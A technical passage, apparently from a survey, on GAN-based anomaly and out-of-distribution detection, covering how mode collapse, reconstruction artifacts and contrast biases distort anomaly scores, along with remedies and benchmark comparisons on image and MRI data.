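| Threshold | Covered classes flagged | Dropped class flagged | All normal inputs flagged | OOD inputs caught |
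|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| 7.5 | 0% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| 3.5 | 0% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

If an operator allows 5% false alarms, the threshold is 10. This threshold flags half of the dropped class, no other normal inputs, and no OOD inputs. The AUROC is still 0.9, because a random OOD input scores higher than 90% of normal inputs.

The threshold of 3.5 catches every OOD input but also flags the entire dropped class. If 1% of inputs are OOD, then 10,000 inputs produce 100 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only 9% of alarms are correct. The false alarms also affect the same people every time, such as musicians if the dropped class is bags with musical instruments.

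If the dropped class makes up only 1% of normal inputs, the AUROC in the same situation is 0.99, but any threshold that catches the OOD inputs also flags every member of that class. GANs are most likely to drop rare classes, and dropping a rare class lowers the AUROC least.

A one-class test can reveal that a generator's outputs have too little variety, but it can't reveal a dropped class, because there is only one class to learn. In a leave-one-out test with nine normal classes, one dropped class would limit the AUROC to 0.89 if the scores came in the same order.

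### Measuring what the generator leaves out

The simplest check is to generate many images, label them with a classifier, and compare the class shares with those in the training data. The sample has to be large, because if a class makes up 0.1% of the output, 1,000 generated images will contain none of it 37% of the time. Wu and colleagues point out that a class count also does not measure variety, since a thousand copies of one 7 give the same count as a thousand different 7s.

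#### Missing objects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for missing objects instead of missing classes. They used a network that assigns every pixel of an image to one of 336 types of object, and compared the pixel counts in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images. The Fréchet Segmentation Distance (FSD) summarises the differences:

$$\mathrm{FSD} = \|\mu_g - \mu_t\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

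Here μ_g and μ_t are the average pixel counts in generated and training images, and Σ_g and Σ_t are their covariances. With a single type of object, the formula reduces to the squared difference in averages plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the pixel count for curtains averages 10 with a standard deviation of 4 in training images, but averages 7 with a standard deviation of 2 in generated ones, the FSD is 9 + 4 = 13.

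For three GANs trained on photographs of bedrooms, the FSD was 428.4 for a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty (WGAN-GP), 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. WGAN-GP made too few beds, curtains and cushions. Even StyleGAN made too few doors, wardrobes and people.

Bau and colleagues then tried to reconstruct real photographs that contained the missing objects. A search through all the layers of a large generator tends to get stuck, so they searched for an input to its later layers instead. This gives the generator more freedom than a latent search does, because the later layers can make every image that the whole network can. Any image they can't make is therefore one the whole network can't make either.

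The generator omitted the missing objects entirely rather than blurring or distorting them. When it reconstructed a photograph of a church with a person in front, it left out the person, and it left out fences too. A detector would likewise leave the person out when reconstructing a normal photograph, and its difference map would then mark the person as an anomaly.

#### Missing variety

To measure variety within a class, Wu and colleagues take one generated face, generate many others, and use a face-recognition network to compute their average similarity to the first, s. Their score, 1/(1 − log s), is 1 if all the images are identical to the chosen face and 0.18 if s is 0.01. They found that the leading GANs of 2021 still overproduced some faces. The method needs no class labels or training data.

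Two other common measures, recall and coverage, compare images by the features of a pretrained network. Recall counts the real images that fall within the neighbourhood of at least one generated image, where each neighbourhood extends to that image's k-th nearest generated neighbour. Coverage uses neighbourhoods around the real images instead, and counts how many contain a generated image. Recall can be misleadingly high because a few scattered outputs have large neighbourhoods.

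Lin and colleagues used both measures to test a remedy for many-to-one collapse. They add a network that receives a batch of generated images and is trained to match each image to the latent vector that produced it. If all 64 images in a batch are the same, the network can do no better than chance, and its loss is log 64, or about 4.2. If it matches every image correctly with certainty, the loss is 0. The generator is also trained to lower this loss, so it learns to produce distinguishable images from different vectors. The table compares results with and without this "pairing" on points arranged in a ring and on CIFAR-10.

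| Data | Training method | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | GAN | 0.754 | 0.336 |
| Ring | GAN with gradient penalty | 0.948 | 0.372 |
| Ring | GAN with pairing | 0.962 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN2 | 0.425 | 0.637 |
| CIFAR-10 | StyleGAN2 with pairing | 0.423 | 0.731 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | StyleGAN2 | 0.575 | 0.780 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | StyleGAN2 with pairing | 0.578 | 0.784 |

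On the ring, the gradient penalty raised recall to 0.948, but coverage was 0.372, which means most points were still bunched together. Pairing more than doubled the coverage. On CIFAR-10, pairing helped when training didn't use data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images. With augmentation, coverage was already higher and pairing added almost nothing.

Missing clusters required a different remedy, which combined pairing with the gradient penalty. On a mixture of Gaussian clusters, pairing alone raised recall from 0.184 to 0.494 but left one cluster uncovered. Adding the gradient penalty raised recall to 0.957.

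#### Matching images one to one

*CADMA* (2026) argues that ordinary coverage is too generous because one generated image can cover many real ones. It instead pairs real images one-to-one with nearby generated images, making as many pairs as possible. Capacity-aware coverage is the share of real images that are paired.

Suppose there are 20 real images, ten in cluster A and ten in cluster B, and 20 generated images. Each image counts as near every other image in its cluster.

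| Generated images in A and B | Ordinary coverage | Capacity-aware coverage | "Dropping" score | "Collapse" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 19 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0 and 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the single generated image in cluster A covers all ten real images but can pair with only one. The dropping score counts real images that are covered but unpaired, and the collapse score counts surplus generated images. These names are easy to misread, because the dropping score falls to zero when cluster A disappears completely, and only the two coverage columns show the loss.

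In tests where the correct coverage was known, capacity-aware coverage was off by 0.027 on average, compared with 0.209 for ordinary coverage. On ImageNet photographs, capacity-aware coverage averaged 0.527 for three GANs and 0.708 for six diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. StyleGAN-XL had the highest coverage of the GANs, at 0.571. On CIFAR-10, it made too many red cars and no old-style aircraft or roosters.

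Measures such as capacity-aware coverage are good for choosing between generators, but they can't replace a count of false alarms. A capacity-aware coverage of 0.571, for example, does not mean that a detector would wrongly flag 43% of normal images. Many of the real images without a partner may have a generated image nearby that a search could find. Some real images that do have a partner may share similar features with it but differ a lot in pixels.

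### From collapse to detection errors

The studies above measured collapse in generation and did not test OOD detection. Studies of detection have the opposite weakness.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2019), in *adVAE*, come closest to blaming detection errors on collapse. They compared detectors on five tabular datasets, training on 80% of the normal records and testing on the other 20% plus all the outliers.

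| Detector | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Plain GAN | 0.714 |
| MO-GAAL (several generators) | 0.845 |
| WGAN-GP | 0.867 |
| Autoencoder | 0.928 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.933 |

They attribute the GANs' poor results to mode collapse, in which a GAN learns only part of the normal data and then flags the rest as anomalous. They did not measure collapse, and they note that it is hard to notice in tabular data. The training loss doesn't show it, and people can't judge the variety of generated records by looking at them, the way they can with images.

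Their explanation fits the residual better than the discriminator's output, which is the score they used. In theory, the discriminator gives a dropped class the most normal output possible. Suppose the generator makes only one of ten equally common classes. D\* is then 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 0.09, on that class and 1 on the nine dropped classes, so the false alarms fall on the class the generator learned. A real discriminator may behave differently, and collapse could have hurt these detectors in more than one way. The autoencoders' lead does fit the idea that a model is less likely to leave out training records when its loss has a term for each one.

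Direct evidence would be a list of false alarms by class for a generator known to have dropped a class. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Han and colleagues, who tested GAN ensembles, provide one. Webster and colleagues' search experiments on CIFAR-10 come closer to direct evidence about the residual, but the researchers did not break the errors down by class or test detection.

### Remedies and their detection results

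#### Wasserstein losses

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same whether a dropped class is close to the generator's output or far from it. The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far, so it falls steadily as the output moves closer to the class. If a class with 10% of the data lies at a distance of 5, dropping it adds 0.5 to the Wasserstein distance. At a distance of 2, dropping it adds 0.2. The critic can therefore provide a useful gradient before the generator produces anything like the missing class. A class with 1% of the data at a distance of 5 adds only 0.05, so the generator may still drop rare classes.

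Wang and colleagues found that WGAN-GP beat the plain GAN on all five datasets. Better coverage may not be the reason, because changing the loss also replaced the discriminator with a critic, which supplies the anomaly score. The Wasserstein GAN that Bau and colleagues tested had a high FSD, which is a reason not to rely on the loss alone, although their three GANs also differed in architecture.

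#### Several generators: MO-GAAL

*Generative Adversarial Active Learning for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses generated points as stand-ins for outliers, not as reconstructions. The method builds on a classifier that separates the data from points scattered evenly through space. Normal records lie where the data is dense, so records in sparse regions look more like the scattered points. Covering a high-dimensional space evenly would take far too many points, so a generator learns to place them in and around the data, where they are most informative.

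If the generator collapses, the points it generates gather around one part of the data and leave the boundary elsewhere undefined. Stopping training early would avoid this, but it is hard to know when to stop without labelled outliers. MO-GAAL therefore uses several generators with different objectives, so that together their points surround the whole dataset.

In Wang and colleagues' comparison, MO-GAAL had a mean AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.714 for the plain GAN and 0.928 for the autoencoder. On a dataset of pen-written digits, however, its average precision was 0.308, lower than the plain GAN's 0.362. Wang and colleagues object that MO-GAAL stops training its generators before they converge, so it is impossible to know exactly what the model has learned.

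#### GAN ensembles

Han and colleagues train three generators and three discriminators together. Each training step picks one of each at random, so every generator learns from every discriminator. The anomaly score is the average over all nine generator-discriminator pairs. The ensemble takes about three times as long to run as a single model.

The table gives mean AUROCs for a single model and for the ensemble. OCT is a set of retinal scans in which healthy eyes count as normal and three diseases count as anomalies. I calculated the MNIST averages from the results for each digit, because two of the printed averages don't match those results.

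| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | OCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 0.790 → 0.857 | 0.611 → 0.685 | 0.666 → 0.800 |
| GANomaly | 0.768 → 0.830 | 0.620 → 0.714 | 0.637 → 0.741 |
| Skip-GANomaly | not tested | 0.731 → 0.868 | 0.766 → 0.869 |

These gains are the most consistent of any remedy here. f-AnoGAN gives the fairest comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because Han and colleagues copied the single-model results for the other two from earlier papers. With ships as the held-out class, going from one generator and discriminator to three of each raised the AUROC by 36% on average, but going from three to seven added little.

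Recovering dropped classes probably doesn't explain much of these gains. They are as large on OCT as elsewhere, although OCT's normal data is a single class. Han and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better discriminator features. More variety within the normal class could also have contributed, but they did not measure it.

Averaging residuals across generators also compensates poorly for a dropped class. Suppose two of three generators reproduce an umbrella with a residual of 1, and the third, which has dropped umbrellas, has a residual of 10. The average is 4, still high enough to cause a false alarm, while the minimum is 1. But taking the minimum makes OOD inputs easier to miss, because only one generator needs to reproduce them. Nothing in the training makes the generators differ, so all three may also drop the same rare class.

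#### One generator per class

Giving each class its own generator avoids images in between classes and also stops common classes from crowding out rare ones. *Cluster Aggregated GAN (CAG)*, by Guo, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2025), does this for the electricity use of household appliances. A coffee maker has one main cycle and several rarer ones, such as warming up or standing by, and a single generator mostly learns the main one. CAG sorts the recordings into clusters by shape and trains a generator on each. For appliances that are always on, such as refrigerators, it uses a single recurrent network instead.

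CAG's mean coverage over eleven appliances was 0.511. The competing GANs whose overall distributions were closest to the real data had coverage below 0.05. One of them, CNN-GAN, produced the same refrigerator waveform every time. Coverage for the refrigerator was 0 with CNN-GAN and 0.725 with CAG. CAG doesn't use clusters for the refrigerator, so clustering can't be the only reason for its advantage.

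Guo and colleagues built CAG to generate data, not to detect anomalies. In a detector, searching every generator would take more computation as the number of classes grew. A rare class would still have few training examples, and a clustering algorithm might not separate it from a common class.

#### Balancing the classes

When labels are available, a single GAN can also learn to generate enough examples of rare classes. One of Rangwani's methods uses a classifier to track which classes the generator produces and pushes it to produce them all equally often. Another limits the growth of certain weights in the generator's batch normalisation layers, which grow sharply when the generator collapses. This improved generation on long-tailed data. Monitoring those weights during training might also help a detector's builder notice collapse early, though the effect on false alarms is untested.

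### When better coverage makes detection worse

A more versatile generator can often reproduce more OOD images too, so reducing mode collapse helps detection only if the scores of OOD inputs don't fall too much along with those of normal inputs.

In the ten-class example, suppose a better generator lowers the dropped class's scores to the same range as the other classes' scores, so all normal scores are spread evenly from 0 to 3. The OOD scores, which ranged from 4 to 7, also fall.

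| OOD scores after the change | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 4 to 7 | 1.00 |
| 2 to 5 | 0.94 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.78 |

The AUROC was 0.9 with the dropped class. If OOD scores fall to between 1 and 4, the fix does more harm than the dropped class did, at least by this measure. The false alarms become fairer, though, because they no longer all fall on one class.

Some of the ensemble results fit this pattern. With the digit 8 held out, f-AnoGAN's AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.830, although its average over all digits rose. Together, the three generators may have learned to make images closer to an 8. Differences between training runs could also explain a drop of this size. Separate residuals for normal and held-out images would settle which explanation is right, but Han and colleagues don't report them.

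### Listing errors by class

A detector's builder can find dropped classes with normal data alone, provided it has labels:

1. Score a set of normal images that the GAN did not train on, and set the threshold that flags 5% of them.
2. For each class, record the number of images flagged and the median residual.
3. Generate at least 10,000 images, label them with a classifier, and record each class's share.
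4. For any class with many false alarms, repeat the search from several starting points, to rule out a failed search or encoder error.

Suppose the test set has 200 images of each digit. The results might look like this:

| Digit | Flagged, out of 200 | Median residual, compared with all digits | Share of generated images | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.9 times | 11% | No problem |
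| 7 | 50 | 4 times | 0% | Dropped class |
| 2 | 20 | 1 time | 12% | Too little variety |
| 8 | 20 | 2 times | 10% | Harder to reconstruct |

The median residual is ordinary for the 2s but high for the 8s. The alarms on 2s come from a minority of images, so looking at the flagged ones should show what they have in common, such as a loop at the bottom. Nearly all the 8s have high residuals, perhaps only because an 8 has more ink than most digits.

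Training a second generator on the suspected class alone helps confirm the cause. If the residuals fall sharply, the network can learn the class but failed to when trained on all the classes together. If they stay high, the class is hard for this type of generator, and fixing mode collapse won't help.

Without labels, clusters of normal images in the feature space of a pretrained network can substitute for classes, although a larger cluster may hide a rare class. Rare classes also need enough test images. With 200 images, a 5% threshold flags ten on average, with a standard deviation of about three, so 20 flags are a clear warning. With 20 images, the same threshold flags one on average, and it flags three or more by chance about 8% of the time.

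## Visual artifacts and misleading pixel distances

A generator's reconstructions contain small errors even when it has learned every normal class and the search works well. These errors raise the scores of normal inputs, and their size often depends on an image's contrast or level of detail rather than on how unfamiliar the image is.

### Where generated images go wrong

Most generators start from a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in stages. Many use transposed convolution, also called deconvolution, in which each number adds a patch of values to the larger grid. If the patches in a row are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, neighbouring patches overlap by one pixel. If every patch adds 1, the values in the row then alternate between 1 and 2 when they should be equal. In two dimensions, the overlaps produce a checkerboard pattern.

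*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) found that the checkerboard pattern disappears in a variety of settings if the network resizes the grid and then applies an ordinary convolution. AnoGAN's DCGAN uses transposed convolution, while later generators such as StyleGAN resize first. Images from these later generators look cleaner, but *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020) still found traces of the enlargement in their frequency spectra, which separate broad shapes from fine detail.

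Resizing also causes blur. In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) trained generators to reproduce just ten images, pixel by pixel, without a discriminator. On small pictures of faces, the typical pixel error works out at about 1.8% of the brightness range with bilinear resizing, compared with 0.8% for a method equivalent to transposed convolution. On artificial images full of fine detail, the errors were about 8.8% with bilinear resizing and 1.2% with the other method. If a generator can't memorise the fine texture of ten images, a latent search is unlikely to find an output that matches the fine texture of a new one.

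A search or encoder can also return a latent vector from which the generator produces no recognisable image. Berg and colleagues suggest that, in their detector, normal data clusters away from the origin of the latent space and vectors near the origin behave like noise.

| Fault | Effect on the residual | Effect on discriminator features |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | Adds error across the image | Can be large, if the discriminator has learned to reject the pattern |
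| Blur | Adds error along edges | Depends on whether the discriminator notices blur |
| Lost fine texture | Adds error on textured inputs | Probably small when the texture is faint |
| Latent vector that decodes to noise | Very high | Probably very high |

*Adversarial Audio Synthesis* (2018) notes that image discriminators can learn to reject checkerboard patterns because real images rarely contain them. This helps train a generator but complicates feature matching. Every reconstruction carries the generator's artifacts, so its features may differ from the input's even when the content matches perfectly. DisCoPatch can use this sensitivity only because it scores inputs without reconstructing them.

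Artifacts harm detection because they add different amounts to different scores. If they added the same amount to every score, the ranking would not change. Odena and colleagues observed, for example, that checkerboards are most prominent in images with strong colours. Suppose OOD inputs score 4 points higher than normal ones on average, and both groups have a standard deviation of 2. If the scores follow normal distributions, the AUROC is 0.92. Artifacts that add an independent error with a standard deviation of 4 to both groups reduce it to 0.74, although the average gap is still 4 points.

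### Small anomalies behind reconstruction errors

Reconstruction errors matter most when the anomaly is faint. If a lesion makes tissue brighter by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a slightly blurred edge elsewhere in the reconstruction is off by 0.1, the edge gets a higher per-pixel anomaly score than the lesion.

In *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022) studied this problem using 800 brain MRI scans of healthy young adults. In each test image, they filled a disc of radius 20 pixels with a single shade between black (0) and white (1). They used a blurred copy of the original healthy image as the reconstruction, which imitates a model that always removes the anomaly but makes ordinary errors everywhere else.

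Even slight blurring sharply reduced average precision for discs with a brightness between 0.2 and 0.6. Brain tissue in these scans averages about 0.45, so those discs are close in brightness to the tissue they replace. Texture hardly affected detection. Randomly shuffling the pixels inside the disc, which destroys all the anatomy there, made it about as hard to detect as a flat grey disc of average brightness.

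Sharper reconstruction improved detection when Meissen and colleagues gave trained autoencoders the healthy image to reconstruct. But when they gave them the image with the disc in it, as would happen in use, the ranking of the models reversed. The larger autoencoders copied more of the anomaly, and performance fell most for the VQ-VAE, which was the most accurate model. Meissen and colleagues tested no GANs, but a GAN's residual has the same form, and a more versatile generator may also copy anomalies. They expect the problem to be milder in colour images, because these methods work well in factory inspection.

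*Evaluation of pseudo-healthy image reconstruction for anomaly detection with deep generative models* (2024) found a similar effect in brain PET scans, which show how much energy tissue uses. It simulated 5% to 70% reductions in activity, and the model's reconstruction error hid the mild ones.

*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers, 2025), a much larger benchmark, trained six detectors, none of them a GAN, on nearly 3,000 healthy scans of each of two MRI types. These detectors too missed small and low-contrast lesions more often. Cutting the training set to 3% made almost no difference to lesion detection for five of the methods it compared, so collecting more healthy scans is unlikely to solve the problem. Reconstruction methods, especially those based on diffusion, still found lesions best overall, which is a reason to keep reconstruction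 and improve how detectors measure the difference between a scan and its reconstruction.

Studies disagree on whether such detectors do better than simply looking for bright spots. Meissen and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which the brightness of the scan, after a contrast adjustment, beat most trained detectors. In *MIRTO* (2026), an evaluation protocol for brain MRI, three residual-based models instead beat raw brightness on the same type of scan at every matched operating point. They did so by 0.28 to 0.46 in Dice score, which measures the overlap between the flagged area and the true lesion from 0 to 1. The claim that these models only detect white objects is therefore too sweeping, although size still almost completely separated the lesions they found from those they missed.

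#### A new scanner can look like a disease

MRI brightness has no standard unit. *IterMask3D* (2025) notes that the brightness range varies between scanners and settings, and that a large shift can impair a detector trained on one range.

Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021), in *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, trained a variational autoencoder on healthy scans from one source. Its average reconstruction error separated normal slices from slices with artificial lesions with an AUROC of 0.87, and almost as well from lesion-free slices from another source, with an AUROC of 0.84. A disease detector based on this error would therefore tend to raise false alarms on lesion-free scans from the other source. Matching the brightness distributions of the two sources did not help (AUROC 0.85).

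The lesion-free slices came from patients with brain tumours. Frotscher and colleagues object to treating such slices as healthy, and some of the 0.84 may reflect real disease. Heer and colleagues argue that f-AnoGAN has the same weakness, because it also treats anything unlike its training data as a lesion.

### When a plain image beats a normal one

A plain OOD image can score lower than a detailed normal one. Suppose each image has four pixels, normal images contain stripes, and the generator can make stripes of any strength but tends to make them too faint.

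| | Input | Reconstruction | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, strong stripes | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.7 | 0.20 |
| OOD, faint step | 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.05 |

The normal image scores four times as high as the OOD image, even though the pattern is right only in the reconstruction of the normal image. Its pixels differ so much in brightness that a slight error in contrast raises the score more than getting the OOD image's faint pattern entirely wrong.

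Min-max rescaling stretches each image so that its darkest pixel becomes 0 and its brightest becomes 1:

$$w(x) = \frac{x - \min(x)}{\max(x) - \min(x)}$$

It is applied separately to each input and its reconstruction. The normal image and its reconstruction both become 0, 1, 0, 1, so the error is zero. The OOD image becomes 0, 0, 1, 1 and its reconstruction becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, so the mean error is 0.5, which is now correctly higher than the normal image's.

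#### The cell-image test

Berg and colleagues tried this rescaling on f-AnoGAN with their microscope images of cells and debris, and with CIFAR-10 cars as normal. The figures are AUROCs.

| f-AnoGAN score | Cells, clean training data | Cells, 2% anomalies | Cars, clean training data | Cars, 2% anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Residual | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
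| Residual after rescaling | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

On cells, the generator and encoder stayed the same, so the improvement in AUROC from 0.40 to 0.78 came entirely from changing how the difference was measured. An AUROC of 0.40 means debris usually had a lower residual than cells. Berg and colleagues explain that low-contrast images get low residuals, though they don't report the contrast of the two groups. Reversing the score would have given only 0.60, so rescaling did more than correct its direction.

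With 256 images of each kind, a gain of 0.38 is far too large to be chance. But the result for cars barely rose above 0.5. f-AnoGAN's generator failed to make convincing images on that dataset, so there was no good match for rescaling to recover.

Rescaling each image separately also discards information. An underexposed image may look normal once rescaled, even if darkness is the fault the detector is supposed to find. A single dead pixel can change the scale of the whole image, and an image of one colour makes the formula divide by zero.

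#### House numbers and photographs

The same bias can almost completely reverse a detector's ranking. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) scored images by the reconstruction error of an ordinary autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10. With SVHN's house numbers as OOD, the AUROC was 0.080, so the house number had a lower error than the CIFAR-10 photograph in 92% of pairs. Adjusting the colour, brightness and contrast of each house number to minimise its error lowered the AUROC to 0.000.

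This bias also appears in methods that don't use reconstruction. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that a diffusion model had lower losses on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, whichever of the two it was trained on. Plain images are easier to predict, even for a model trained on a different kind of image. By contrast, *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), which uses a classifier's internal features, found simple OOD images easier to detect than complex ones. A dataset on which a GAN performs poorly may therefore favor another detector for reasons unrelated to how well that detector recognizes content.

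### Adversarial images

The residual has limited power to detect adversarial images, because the attacker needs only a slight change to fool a classifier. If δ is that change and d(x) is again the distance to the closest image the generator can make, then

$$|d(x + \delta) - d(x)| \le \|\delta\|$$

If an attack adds δ to an image, the generator can still produce the original image's closest match, so the reconstruction error can rise by at most ‖δ‖. Suppose normal images have an average pixel error of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the attack changes each pixel by no more than 0.01. Even if the error rises by the full 0.01 for every altered image, the AUROC is only about 0.59.

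Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, report that the discriminator often can't detect such changes either. They compared f-AnoGAN with their own detectors, which use GANs that learn each class separately and check whether the image fits the class the classifier chose, not just whether it looks normal. For example, if the classifier reads an altered 6 as a 7, the image may still look like a normal digit even though it doesn't look much like a 7.

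The table gives the average share of altered images that each method detected at false-alarm rates from 0% to 20%, calculated from the published partial areas under the curve. Random scoring would detect 10%. The ranges show how this average varies across attacks.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN | 44–50% | 28–29% | 26–33% |
| Per-class residual | 76–81% | 9–13% | not reported |
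| Per-class discriminator | 93–99% | 91–95% | 75–79% |

f-AnoGAN did better than chance but missed most of the altered photographs. The per-class residual was near chance on CIFAR-10, where the generator reconstructed even unaltered images badly. The discriminator did much better once it had a class to check against, which suggests that the original GAN scores failed partly because they never used the classifier's answer.

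The better results assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. When Wang and colleagues let the attack account for their discriminator and change images by any amount, it could get every image past both the classifier and the detector, though this required larger changes than defeating the classifier alone. A GAN score can help flag unfamiliar content, but a low score is not evidence that nobody has tampered with an image.

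### Better ways to measure the difference

#### Perceptual distances

A perceptual distance, such as the widely used LPIPS, compares two images by their features in a pretrained network instead of pixel by pixel. Because LPIPS features cover small regions, an edge one pixel out of place should count for less, and a change in texture for more. The structural similarity index (SSIM) also compares groups of neighbouring pixels, but Frotscher and colleagues consider it only a partial solution and note that nobody has yet designed such a measure specifically for brain MRI.

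Perceptual distances don't necessarily remove the effect of image complexity. *AEROBLADE* (2024), which recognises generated images by their reconstruction error, measured that error with LPIPS and still had to consider how it varied with complexity.

*Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (2026) combines LPIPS with a correction for the errors typical of normal scans. For brain scans, it also compares a "healed" reconstruction, meant to look normal, with an ordinary reconstruction instead of with the input. The two reconstructions should share many of the model's artifacts, which then largely cancel out. The idea is promising for GANs too, but it fails if the ordinary reconstruction also loses the anomaly.

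#### Normalised residuals

Another option is to divide each pixel's error by how much that pixel normally varies. An error of 0.10 where the standard deviation is 0.10 gives a score of 1, while an error of 0.06 where it is 0.02 gives a score of 3. *Leveraging healthy population variability in deep learning unsupervised anomaly detection* (2023) did this for brain PET scans, using the variation among healthy training images. The correlation between the resulting map and the simulated anomalies rose modestly, from 0.441 to 0.487. The method also needs aligned images, in which the same pixel always shows the same part of the brain, so it would make little sense for photographs of cars.

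*ARES* (2022) adapts the correction to each input instead. It points out that using a squared residual assumes errors have the same spread for normal inputs everywhere in the latent space. ARES avoids this assumption by comparing an input's residual with those of normal inputs nearby in the latent space. In the stripes example, an error of 0.20 would be unremarkable if similar images usually had 0.19, while an error of 0.05 would stand out if they usually had 0.02.

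Normalising each image by its own statistics can hurt a detector with a single threshold, which needs scores that are comparable across inputs. *MIRTO* tested the brightness of FLAIR scans, a type of MRI on which many lesions look bright, after putting each subject's scan on its own scale. On average, this ranked the points within one subject's brain better than the three residual models did, but it lost that advantage when the evaluation pooled all the subjects, because the same score meant different things in different brains.

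#### Correcting for complexity

The size of an image's PNG file roughly measures its complexity, since plain images compress well. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) tested a correction that subtracts this size from an anomaly score based on likelihood, the probability density that a generative model assigns to an image. The table gives AUROCs with and without the correction.

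| Normal data / OOD data | Likelihood alone | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA (faces) | 0.496 | 0.615 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 |
| CelebA / CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 |
| CelebA / SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 |

The correction fixed the best-known failure, CIFAR-10 against SVHN, but made three of the other four results worse. Testing it only with CIFAR-10 as the normal data would have made it look much better than it is.

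These results concern likelihoods, which can be measured in the same unit as file size (bits per pixel value). A GAN residual isn't measured in bits, so subtracting file size from it directly would be arbitrary. It would be more sensible to use held-out normal images to estimate the usual residual for each file size, then score an input by how far its residual exceeds that estimate. If an OOD image is plainer than any normal one, though, this requires extrapolating to smaller file sizes.

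### Checking what the score follows

A detector's builder can check for these biases without retraining anything:

1. For each held-out normal image, record the anomaly score, the average brightness, the contrast (the standard deviation of the pixels) and the PNG file size.
2. Plot the score against each of the other three. A correlation of 0.8 with contrast, for instance, means that a straight line in contrast accounts for 64% of the variation in normal scores.
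3. Halve the contrast of some normal images and score them again. If the scores also fall by about half, the residual mostly follows contrast.
4. If test anomalies are available, use brightness, contrast and file size as detectors in their own right, in both directions, and compare their AUROCs with the GAN's.
5. Compute the GAN's AUROC again using only normal and OOD images of similar contrast and file size.

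A correlation in the second step doesn't prove a fault, because detailed images may be legitimately harder to reconstruct. The last step is more informative. If the AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.55 among matched images, most of the apparent detection came from simple statistics. If it rises, those statistics were obscuring a useful signal, and a normalised residual is worth trying.

Both groups of images also need the same resizing and compression. Bomatter and colleagues describe another group's experiment in which a diffusion-based detector had to tell CIFAR-10 from CelebA. Its AUROC was 0.999 when the lower-resolution images were enlarged, which blurred them, and 0.502 when the higher-resolution images were shrunk instead.

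## How GAN scores compare with other detectors

Recent papers mostly use GANomaly and f-AnoGAN as baselines for newer detectors. How far they trail those detectors depends on the kind of data and on whether the task is to flag a whole image or find the abnormal pixels in it.

### Factory products and surfaces

Most research on industrial defects uses MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of products and materials such as hazelnuts, cables and carpet. Each of its 15 categories is a separate one-class test. According to *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2021), the dataset contains 5,354 images, 1,725 of them for testing. That leaves about 240 training images per category, which is very little data for a GAN.

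The same paper introduced PatchCore, which passes normal images through a network pretrained on ImageNet and stores the features of a representative selection of small patches. It scores a new image by how far its patch features are from the nearest stored ones, without reconstructing anything, so blurry reconstructions and dropped classes can't affect the score. Researchers are still extending the method, for example in *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026), which describes MVTec AD as the standard benchmark for this task.

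In *GRD-Net*, Ferrari, Fraccaroli and Lamma (2026) compared GANomaly with PatchCore, DRÆM and their own detector. DRÆM trains on normal images with artificial defects added. One of its networks restores the clean image, and another compares the damaged and restored images to mark the defect. The table gives AUROCs for whole images.

| MVTec AD category | GANomaly | DRÆM | PatchCore | GRD-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
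| Hazelnut | 0.785 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Metal nut | 0.700 | 0.987 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Pill | 0.743 | 0.979 | 0.970 | 0.985 |
| Cable | 0.757 | 0.918 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Average | 0.746 | 0.971 | 0.990 | 0.995 |

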